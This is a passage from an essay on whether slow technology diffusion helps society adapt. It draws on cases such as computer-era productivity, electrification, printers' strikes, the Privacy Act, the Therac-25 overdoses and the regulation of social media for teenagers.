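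The economist Daniel Sichel argued in 1997 that the small gains from computers were unsurprising, because hardware and software earned such a small share of national income that even their very rapid growth could add only about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth. David accepted that this might be true but objected that it could not explain why TFP growth had collapsed. Sichel's argument does not need to explain the collapse if it had causes unrelated to computers. For the 1980s, his argument is an alternative to David's, because it attributes the small gains to businesses not having many computers yet rather than to their failure to reorganise around them.

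David nevertheless makes a good case that offices at first used personal computers much as factories had used the first motors. Firms tended to start with the uses that disturbed the organisation least. Large firms often connected personal computers to their existing mainframes and had them imitate the cheaper display terminals that staff already used. Personal computers also replaced the dedicated word processors of the 1970s, which did one job for typists who produced contracts and forms all day. The new machines could do far more, and people used them for better-looking reports and presentations, but the division of work in the office hardly changed. Even a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to call when the equipment failed.

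He adds that some of the benefits never appeared in the statistics. For example, customers could now book a flight by telephone at any hour, but this convenience did not count as additional output.

Productivity growth eventually picked up. American output per hour rose by only 0.83 per cent a year from 1988 to 1996, but its growth returned to around 2 per cent from 1997. Early in 2000, David still thought the improvement might be temporary. It faded around the mid-2000s, so computers never brought an economy-wide surge comparable to that of the 1920s.

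Firm-level data link the gains to reorganisation more directly than the national figures do. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, computers contributed about as much to output as an ordinary investment would, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were also making large, slow investments in new ways of working. But they inferred those investments from the delay, so their result could also reflect other differences between firms that bought many computers and those that bought few.

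### The productivity J-curve

The time and money a firm spends on reorganising can also distort its recorded productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that national accounts measure spending on machines fairly well but mostly miss spending on training, new procedures and redesigned work. This missed spending builds what economists call "intangible capital".

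Take an invented firm with 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. In each of the first two years of computerisation, ten of them do nothing but training and redesign, so the firm sells only 90 units. But those ten workers have also produced something, namely 10 units a year of intangible capital. In the third year everyone returns to ordinary work, and the new system raises output to 126. By then the firm has 20 units of intangible capital, and we can suppose that these contribute as much to production each year as 5 more workers would. The two ways of calculating productivity are:

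recorded productivity = recorded output / recorded inputs

full productivity = (recorded output + intangible investment) / (recorded inputs + services of intangible capital)

| Year | Recorded productivity | Full productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 90/100 = 0.90 | (90 + 10)/100 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 90/100 = 0.90 | (90 + 10)/100 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 126/100 = 1.26 | 126/(100 + 5) = 1.20 |

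The firm never became less productive, and its productivity rose by 20 per cent, but its recorded figures show two bad years followed by a 40 per cent improvement in one year. Plotted over time, these figures form a rough J, dipping and then rising above their starting level. Official statistics therefore understate productivity growth while businesses are building up intangible capital and overstate it when they collect the returns.

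In the working version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) applied the idea to the United States and estimated that TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. By these estimates, official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. Most of this came from software, so businesses were apparently still investing heavily in the changes that go with it, decades after they first bought computers.

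These estimates depend on a model, because nobody can observe most intangible capital directly. Using the J-curve to defend a technology that has disappointed so far is also risky, because during the dip a firm building something valuable looks the same in the accounts as one wasting its money. Similarly, David expected the whole transition to include spending on "blind alleys" that firms would later abandon.

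### Would a cheap technology be delayed too?

If motors and computers took decades to produce gains mainly because they were expensive and immature, a cheap technology that improves quickly should spread its benefits much faster. A low price would not help much if the delay came from organisations and institutions.

By the late 1980s, price is a poor explanation for the slow gains from computers. Figures from Oliner (1994) show that the quality-adjusted price of computing equipment fell by 11 to 19 per cent a year from 1970 to 1993. At those rates, a given amount of computing cost less than a tenth as much in 1987 as in 1970. Falling prices help explain why so many offices had computers by then, but not why those offices took so long to use them well.

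Rapid improvement may even have prolonged the delay. David argues that constant innovation in software kept people from settling into efficient routines, and that less skilled users lost a lot of time learning each new system. Teachers avoided this problem with graphing calculators because Texas Instruments stopped changing them.

The history of electrification supports both explanations. Alternating-current motors, steam turbines and machine tools all needed further development, and this engineering work accounted for a large part of the delay. But manufacturers also needed a supplier of electricity. In Damron's data, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant were more likely to be electrified than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were not. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they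 had more capital. David and Wright add that American utilities could build large regional networks only after they had largely escaped regulation by town governments. In Britain, Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board in 1926, most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones.

By 1930, Japan's factories were more electrified than America's, although they relied entirely on borrowed technology. David and Wright explain that countries that start later can adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. American manufacturers had spent decades learning to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the factory, and others could then copy them quickly. So at least part of the original delay came from ignorance and did not have to recur everywhere.

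Factories electrified slowly in part because their owners had so much to learn and build, whereas the reassuring argument is that slow spread gave people time to learn. Restricting sales of motors would not have helped manufacturers discover the right layout any sooner, and might well have delayed the discovery. Manufacturers were also learning how to profit from electricity, which is different from learning how to limit its dangers.

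Critics of David's parallel have argued that the two cases cannot be compared because innovation was so much faster in computing than in electricity. David and Wright reply that David's comparisons of falling prices for computing and for electricity refute this objection. They are more cautious about forecasts, warning that a resemblance between two curves may be a coincidence and that the future course of computing depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make. David (1989) had already conceded that the analogy would have "many limitations" if taken very literally.

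Narayanan uses factory electrification as an analogy for AI, to illustrate that a technology spreads fully only after organisations and business models have changed. The evidence from motors and computers supports his expectation of some delay of this kind, even when the technology is cheap. But some of the obstacles to electrification were physical, and they would matter much less for software that runs on computers and networks people already have. Widespread use can also come well before the gains. By 1989 more than a third of American workers had a computer at work, several years before national productivity improved. If a technology does harm through ordinary use, the harm can also occur in those years, before organisations have changed.

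## Opposition to computers in workplaces and government

Many people objected to computers during the decades when businesses were learning to use them. Newspaper printers expected to lose their work, and members of Congress feared that officials would compile files on everyone. Hospital physicists had to deal with a computer-controlled machine that burned patients, and many ordinary users were uneasy. If slow introduction gives the public time to learn, as the reassuring argument claims, we should be able to see how these people used it.

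### Newspaper printers in New York and London

For most of the twentieth century, printers set newspapers on Linotype machines, which cast each line of text in hot metal. Computers could take over part of this work, and photocomposition formed the type photographically, without metal.

New York's newspaper printers belonged to Typographical Union No. 6, known as Big Six. Its president, Bertram Powers, led a 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963 over the move to automated typesetting, according to The New York Sun's *Bert Powers, 84, Headed Union of Typographers*. But when a new paper, the World Journal Tribune, was preparing to publish, he agreed to eliminate 400 printers' jobs. The paper's president told Time that the settlement was expensive in money but not in men.

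By 1973 Powers's position was weakening. That September he disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a trade show, where a salesman told him that the latest photocomposition equipment could make unionised printers irrelevant. The following May the union stopped work at the Daily News and discovered that the paper could print two million copies a day without its members. The website History of Information, the source for both events, calls the stoppage a strike, while the caption to the Tamiment Library's *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out, 42nd Street and 3rd Avenue* calls it a lockout.

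Powers nevertheless won job guarantees in a July 1974 contract that let the New York Times and the Daily News automate their typesetting completely. The guarantees covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Time's *The Press* reported that members accepted the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. The Times printed its last Linotype issue on 2 July 1978, more than fifteen years after the long strike.

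It is unclear why publishers who could already print without the union agreed to this. Perhaps they wanted a long period without strikes, and the guarantee would cost them less each year because they did not have to replace printers who retired. For workers, the contract's weakness was that it did not preserve these jobs after the printers retired. In *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, the historian Joshua Freeman follows five groups of New York workers, including the printers, and finds that their unions had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving such jobs for later generations.

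In London, Rupert Murdoch's company News International published the Sun, the Times and two Sunday papers. It secretly set up a new printing plant at Wapping, away from Fleet Street, where the national papers had their offices. On 24 January 1986 some 5,500 of its workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them. *The Wapping Dispute*, a set of figures from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, reports that 670 new printers did work that had taken 6,800 people in Fleet Street. Members of the electricians' union ran the presses, according to Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)*.

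The unions held out for 54 weeks, during which the police made 1,262 arrests. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that the unions gave up in February 1987 because News International was threatening them with contempt proceedings over mass picketing, which could have stripped them of their assets and probably bankrupted them. The strikers did not get their jobs back.

Only the move to Wapping was abrupt, though people remember the whole change that way. The New York Times had been using photocomposition for seven and a half years by then, so London's printers had more warning than New York's. But they had much less to bargain with, because Murdoch already had a working plant and people to run it. In an account published by History & Policy (2011), one speaker says that the union leaders tried throughout to reach a settlement, while Murdoch was in no hurry.

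The two disputes also differed in ways unrelated to timing. According to that speaker, the British government wanted the unions defeated. *Fatally divided* (2018), an article in *Labor History*, assigns a critical role to feuds inside the largest print union and between the leaders of the two main ones. So we cannot conclude that London's printers would have got New York's terms by bargaining earlier, but the slow spread of the technology clearly did not protect them.

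### The National Data Center and the Privacy Act

In the early 1960s, economists had computers that could analyse large collections of records, but the US government's records were scattered among its agencies. A committee chaired by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles counted more than 600 major data sets in 20 agencies, stored on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. In April 1965 it proposed a national data center that would preserve these records and make them available for research. In *Statistical Déjà Vu*, Kraus (2013) uses the government's files to trace the proposal and its consequences.

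The Bureau of the Budget, which advised the president on spending, hired Edgar Dunn to develop the idea. He argued that researchers needed above all to link records from different sources. To find out whether a training programme raises earnings, for example, a researcher has to link the list of trainees to their tax records. But the ability to link records also made the center dangerous, because an official could use it to compile a file on a particular person.

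Dunn had hardly mentioned privacy, because he was writing for government statisticians and assumed that they all took the protection of personal information for granted. He later called this "a gigantic oversight". According to Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), Congress held four hearings on computers and privacy in 1966 and 1967, where the center's supporters could not clearly explain how their statistical center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers.

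Cornelius Gallagher, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about what an innocent center might become as officials added more information to it. The press was harsher, with the New York Times writing of an "Orwellian nightmare" and the Wall Street Journal calling the plan an "incipient octopus". Dunn told colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had started the row.

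The supporters had some good arguments. A Canadian economist pointed out that the center created no new confidentiality problems and only gathered the existing ones in one place. The head of the Census Bureau's population division noted that nobody had ever caused a scandal by misusing census records. The American Statistical Association supported the center in principle but thought the plan went "too far, too fast".

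By February 1967 the Budget Bureau had conceded that the center would hold only statistical summaries and samples. This did not satisfy Gallagher's subcommittee, which recommended in August 1968 that the government postpone the center until experts had fully explored how to protect privacy. By 1970 officials had stopped working on it.

Gallagher and his colleagues in Congress had time for this debate partly because the system they feared was not yet practical on a large scale. In January 1967 the Census Bureau advised that, with the records and computers of the day, matching most government statistical records would be impossible and matching the rest would be very expensive. This is the best example in these cases of slow technical progress helping the public.

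The hearings also made politicians curious about the records agencies already kept. A Senate subcommittee surveyed the agencies in 1966 and found more than three billion records on individuals. It concluded that much of the information was irrelevant and that agencies did not always enforce their confidentiality rules. Another Senate subcommittee began a longer study in 1971 and identified 858 data banks, although some agencies did not reply. Opponents had stopped the computer center, but Gallagher complained in 1970 that the government had gone ahead with several less ambitious versions of it, including an Army data bank on protest activities.

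A more general answer came from an advisory committee that the Department of Health, Education and Welfare set up in 1972, with the computer specialist Willis Ware as chairman. In July 1973 it published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles:

1. No one may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
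2. People must be able to find out what is in their records and how others use it.
3. They must be able to prevent information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.
4. They must be able to correct their records.
5. Any organisation that keeps such records must make sure that they are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

These principles clearly improved on the arguments of 1966, when one side wanted to stop the center and the other wanted the public to trust it. They apply equally to one large computer and to many small ones, and they allow statisticians to do their work.

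Congress wrote much of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974. As Creative Computing (1976) explained, federal agencies now had to tell people what legal authority they had to ask for information, whether answering was voluntary, and how they would use the answers. Individuals could inspect and copy their records, whether kept on a computer or on cards, and have errors corrected.

The Act's main gap was the private sector. Ware's committee had wanted a code that courts could enforce against all automated systems of personal data, "governmental and private" (quoted in the summary of Bookwire's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*), but Congress imposed the duties on federal agencies. A separate law had covered credit reports since 1970, but the Act did not require insurers, shops or employers to show people their files. It also did not settle how far agencies could compare their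 computer records with each other's, and Congress had to return to that question in 1988.

The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* traces the gap to the hearings of 1966, when Congress decided to protect the public from central data collection by the state and paid too little attention to other dangers. That seems right about Congress, though information about those dangers was available. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Ware, 1973), a paper with almost the same title as the committee's report, discussed record-keeping by private bodies as well as government. Within nine years, specialists had understood the problem and proposed a remedy, but Congress adopted only part of it.

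### The Therac-25 radiation machine

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner assembled the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

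The machine gave two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours it used a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it produced X-rays by firing an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire when the target and filter were not in its path.

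On AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical locks prevented this, and the computer only made the machine more convenient to use. For the Therac-25, AECL left out many of the hardware protections and relied largely on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, building on code that dated back to 1972. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine excluded programming errors.

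Investigators later identified two of these errors. The first occurred when operators typed quickly. If an operator entered "x" for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, one part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part did not register it and kept the X-ray settings. The patient then received the strong beam with neither the target nor the filter in its path.

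The second error was in a variable that should have been zero only when the turntable was in a safe position. The program added one to this variable on each pass through a setup routine, which ran several hundred times before a treatment. The variable was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped its check of the turntable and turned on the beam.

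A normal single dose is about 200 rads, the rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. Several of these patients received more than 10,000.

| Date | Place | What happened to the patient | AECL's first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | The machine could not have done it |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Severe damage to the hip; died of cancer in November | A faulty switch |
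| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Tissue damage that needed surgery; minor disability | The machine could not have done it |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Paralysis; died of complications after five months | An electrical problem at the hospital |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Brain damage; died after three weeks | The typing error, once the hospital had found it |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Died in April of complications, while already terminally ill | The second software error |

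Three of the six therefore died from overdoses or related complications. The Hamilton patient's autopsy gave cancer as the cause of death.

The early reports did not stop the machine's use because each hospital knew only about its own accident. After the first accident, the physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, and AECL's engineers called back three days later to say that it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL told some users to check the turntable, but its letter did not mention that a patient had been injured. AECL then changed the switches and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, although it had never managed to reproduce the fault.

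Staff at Yakima believed that figure. When a patient developed striped burns, they looked for other causes and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL assured them in February 1986 that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. At the time, only manufacturers and importers had to report such accidents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, and hospitals did not have to report them to anyone.

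Even at Tyler, the machine was back in use 17 days after the first accident, and the second followed four days later. The same operator saw the message "Malfunction 54" both times. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked to repeat exactly what she had typed, and after much practice he could produce the fault at will. AECL's engineer could reproduce it only after Hager told him to type faster.

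AECL told its Therac-25 customers by letter to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the hazard, declared the machine defective and demanded a plan for correcting it. AECL and the FDA were still exchanging drafts when the last patient was hurt. According to an AECL manager, the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented that injury, but AECL had not yet installed them. In February 1987, twenty months after the first overdose, regulators in both countries had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine.

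When the machine returned to service later that year, it had an independent circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, a separate sensor for the turntable, and error messages that operators could understand. Regulators and users had pressed for hardware protection. The users drew up their own list of changes at a meeting in March 1987, and a Canadian regulator credited the meeting with producing agreement in one day. The FDA revised its guidelines to cover software, and from 1990 the law required hospitals and clinics to report accidents as well. A government study had found that the FDA was hearing of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

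The small number of machines limited how many patients were hurt, which is an advantage of slow introduction, but it also made the accidents harder to recognise. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients without a serious accident before the first man was burned, so his doctors had good reason to suspect another cause. Without a reliable way to pool reports, more time would mainly have meant more treatments on a faulty machine.

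Developing the product gradually also gave people false confidence. AECL could present the Therac-25 as substantially equivalent to machines already on the market, so it did not have to go through the FDA's stricter approval process. The typing error existed in the Therac-20 too, but there the hardware caught it and only a fuse blew. People took the older machines' years of safe use as evidence that the new one was safe, even though it lacked the hardware that had made them safe.

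### Computer anxiety

Some researchers had dismissed the protests against the National Data Center as fear of an impersonal machine or a failure to understand it. In the 1980s psychologists began to study such fear, which they called "computer anxiety". In 1987 Robert Heinssen, Carol Glass and Luanne Knight published the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale, a questionnaire on which people rated how strongly they agreed with 19 statements. Some statements were about doing damage, such as destroying a lot of information by hitting one wrong key. People with high scores tended to have less experience with computers and to be more anxious about mathematics and tests.

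In a 1999 meta-analysis, Chua, Chen and Wong found that people with more computer experience were generally less anxious about computers, but could not settle how strong the relationship was. Using computers may reduce fear, but the same correlation would appear if anxious people avoided them. Larry Rosen and Michelle Weil, who studied what they called computerphobia, argued that more time using computers would not by itself cure the most anxious people, and developed a treatment programme for them. A slower introduction would have only postponed the problem for such people.

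Anxious users never organised against computers. They did not stop the spread of computers, and it is hard to identify anything they won.

The questionnaires also could not show whether a person's wariness was justified. The operator at Tyler was experienced and comfortable with the Therac-25. She had learned in training that its many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible, and it stopped so often for trivial reasons that she was used to restarting it. Practice had also made her type fast enough to trigger the fault. At the University of Chicago, the older Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived, because beginners edited their entries in ways that experienced operators did not. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at Chicago investigated this pattern and found the same fault in the Therac-20.

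### Delaying a technology or changing its terms

In the 1960s the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer. Powers's union demanded half the wage savings, and the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine. According to Time's *Unions*, journalists at other papers were alarmed because they expected to lose their jobs if the printers' demands forced more papers to close. The union had won a delay, but it had gained the Post's printers no additional protection against later computers.

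In the 1974 contract, the union gave up the delay in return for guaranteed jobs, and the contract's benefits outlasted the Linotypes. The Privacy Act likewise left agencies free to use computers but gave citizens rights over the records. Opponents of calculators in American schools secured time for pencil-and-paper arithmetic in the early grades. In each case, the opponents stopped trying to keep the technology out and asked for something specific that its supporters could accept.

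Delay can still help opponents get better terms. Powers might never have been offered a guarantee if his union had not made automation so difficult in the 1960s. Opponents also need some power over the people introducing the technology. In September 1985, after the Hamilton accident but before four of the six patients were hurt, the clinic's consultant recommended a separate sensor to check the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again the following January. AECL did not agree to install one until February 1987, when the FDA was about to tell hospitals to stop using the machine.

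## Social media: gradual spread and late response

Congress passed the Privacy Act before most of the record-linking it feared was practical. By contrast, half of American adults were using social media before governments did much about its possible harms. People have now had about twenty years to learn from social media, so it is a good test of the claim that slow spread lets the public learn to handle a technology.

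### How quickly Americans took it up

When the Pew Research Center began tracking social media in 2005, 5 per cent of American adults used it. Half did by 2011, and the share later reached 72 per cent. If 72 per cent is the ceiling, a logistic curve through the first two figures has a growth rate r of about 0.57, and use rises from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling in about eight years. Using a ceiling of 79 per cent, the American Economic Association's figure for 2019, hardly changes the result. Alabama's farmers took 8.6 years to switch to hybrid corn and American factories took about 29 to switch to electric motors, so social media spread at a moderate pace.

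Pew's 2025 survey of adults found that 84 per cent used YouTube, 71 per cent Facebook and 50 per cent Instagram, as reported in Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025). Among teenagers, about nine in ten used YouTube and at least six in ten used TikTok and Instagram, but only 31 per cent used Facebook, according to beSpacific's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*. The share of teenagers who said they used the internet "almost constantly" rose from 24 per cent in 2014–15 to 46 per cent in 2022, then fell to 40 per cent in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). That question covers the whole internet, so it is only a rough guide to social media use.

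The product also changed. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that early Facebook had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that two teenagers who sued the main companies blamed their compulsive habits on later features, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Parents who had worked out how to handle the Facebook of 2005 had to start again with TikTok, whereas teachers did not have to relearn the TI-84 Plus.

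### Did it harm adolescents?

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 per cent between 2008 and 2018. Psychologists, notably Jean Twenge, suspected social media, which became popular over roughly the same period. But many other things changed in those years, so the shared timing is poor evidence that social media caused the rise in depression.

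Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found a better comparison in Facebook's early history. The site started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006, and in between it admitted other colleges in stages. The three economists combined the starting dates for 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of students' health. In simplified form, they made the same kind of comparison as Damron did with cotton mills:

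effect = (change at colleges that gained access to Facebook) - (change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same)

The result is reliable only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without Facebook. Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The economists estimate that this is about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 per cent. The effect was strongest among students whose characteristics, such as age and sex, made them most susceptible to mental illness.

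Braghieri and colleagues also calculate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook accounts for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. This is their least secure figure, because they apply an estimate from 2004 to 2006 to a much longer period. They caution that their results do not cover features introduced later, that students reported their own symptoms, and that other age groups may differ. The findings may therefore not apply to thirteen-year-olds using Instagram today.

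In the best-known study on the other side, published in 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large data sets with 355,358 respondents in total. Researchers can define "technology use" and "well-being" in many reasonable ways and control for many different things, so somebody who tries enough combinations will probably find an effect. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran a specification curve analysis, repeating the calculation for a wide range of defensible combinations and examining the results together. More technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation. According to a comment in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, one can hardly predict a teenager's well-being from time spent on devices.

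The two results are closer than they sound. The correlation is the square root of the share of variation explained, so 0.4 per cent corresponds to about 0.06. A teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being, which is not far from the 0.085 in the Facebook study. But the 0.06 figure compares individuals and covers digital technology generally, while the Facebook figure is the effect of bringing the site to a whole college, including any harm to students who never joined but whose friends now socialised without them.

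A factor that explains little of the variation in an outcome can also go with a large difference in risk. Suppose that a tenth of teenagers are heavy users and that 20 per cent of them are depressed, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Heavy users then have twice the risk, but heavy use explains only 0.9 per cent of the variation in who is depressed. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection to another of Orben and Przybylski's papers in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*. They say that in that paper's main data set, depression was twice as common among heavy users of social media as among light users, and that the pattern was clearest among girls. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* adds that several studies with small estimates included television, which has a weaker association with well-being.

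Neither objection settles the direction of causation, since depression may lead teenagers to use their phones more. The Facebook study handles that problem much better and is good evidence of a small average harm among college students. The size of the effect is still uncertain for younger teenagers and current apps.

Facebook's staged opening gave researchers nearly ideal conditions for learning about its effects, and a suitable health survey was already running, but the analysis appeared sixteen years after the site opened to everyone. Researchers could collect such data for only two and a half years, because after September 2006 no colleges were left without access.

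### What governments and courts have done

American law already gave children some protection. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which is older than Facebook, restricts the collection of data about children under 13. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does not allow them on its platforms, but some register with false birth dates, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Most of the official response to the newer worries came late:

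| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | Facebook opens to the general public |
| 2011 | Half of American adults use social media |
| 2017–2019 | Twenge and others link social media to depression; Orben and Przybylski find a very small association |
| Late 2021 | A US Senate committee holds a hearing on social media and mental health |
| 2022 | Braghieri and colleagues publish their study of Facebook's arrival at colleges |
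| 2023 | The US Surgeon General issues an advisory; state attorneys general sue Meta |
| 2024 | The premier of South Australia announces a plan for age restrictions |
| December 2025 | Australia's minimum age of 16 takes effect |
| March 2026 | A Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with 51 attorneys general |

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts and puts no duty on children or parents. By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts, according to Centrum.cz's *Polsko chce zakázat sociální sítě dětem do 15 let*.

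The effect on children was much smaller than that number suggests. In an evaluation by eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent in the first three months, but the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. About half of those who kept their accounts said the platform had never asked them to verify their age. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*, which reports these figures, also describes a study in The BMJ that followed 408 young people and found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect. eSafety's figures cover only a short period, and it plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families over two years.

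The Australian government blames the platforms. It has doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million, and in October 2026 the communications minister said she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. The under-16 ban also faces a High Court challenge for allegedly violating the right to political communication, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*.

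By July 2026 more than 20 countries had introduced or proposed restrictions on children's use of social media, and five had them in force, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. In August France's Constitutional Council rejected a ban for under-15s that had no parental exception, ruling that it interfered disproportionately with freedom of communication. In September the European Commission proposed an EU Kids Act, which would bar children under 13 from having accounts and allow those aged 13 and 14 restricted accounts under parental control. Since 1 November Türkiye has prohibited platforms from serving children under 15 and from offering continuous feeds to those aged 15 to 17, according to Legal 500's *Türkiye’s New Age Verification Regime For Social Media Is Now In Force* (2026). Perrino (2026), in *The World’s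 Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that governments generally prefer regulating how platforms design their services over imposing complete bans.

In the United States, the largest changes have come through lawsuits. The Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million in March 2026. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta and YouTube have both appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict because Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled before it got properly under way and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). Thousands of similar cases are pending. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned data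 privacy and hate speech.

The August settlement will affect many more teenagers than the verdict will. Meta, which denies the states' allegations, agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. For users under 18, it must set a default limit of two hours a day and block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these restrictions. It must also hide the number of "likes", offer a non-personalized feed, and accept an independent auditor. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms. A federal judge approved the settlement within hours.

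### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change at first, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Whether slow spread helps depends on how quickly people learn about a product's harms compared with how quickly they come to depend on it. If a few early users can discover a harm within a year, as a farmer discovers a bad seed, slower spread leaves more time to act before most people depend on the product. But some harms appear only after a large part of a generation has used something for years. In that case, slow spread delays both the discovery and the dependence, and society may be no better prepared.

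Social media was closer to the second case. The early effect at colleges was too small to notice without a large statistical study, and half of American adults were users before the debate about teenage depression became widespread. By then, a teenager who gave up the apps could lose touch with friends who stayed on them. Australia's first results also fit the dilemma, since most children kept using social media, parents knew less about what their children were doing, and more children used messaging apps every day.

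Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct after they find a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By that standard, social media should have been one of the easier technologies to correct, because a company can change a default setting for millions of users without replacing any equipment. California's attorney general expects Meta to make its changes within months.

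### Politics and profit

If the remedies were that easy to apply, perhaps politics and business delayed the response, and we can learn little about speed from this case. There is good evidence for this from Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, who testified that internal studies had found young users exposed to harmful experiences much more often than the company acknowledged publicly. If he is right, parents and legislators could not act on what Meta had learned from its users because they did not know about it.

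Meta also had reasons not to act alone, since a company that restricts its app while its rivals do not can expect to lose users to them. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that holding young people's attention is the business model, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. The center is a campaign group, but the settlement terms also reflect the commercial pressure. Roughly 30 per cent of the money is due only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching terms, according to the privacy group EPIC, and the daily limit falls to one hour if competitors agree to similar restrictions.

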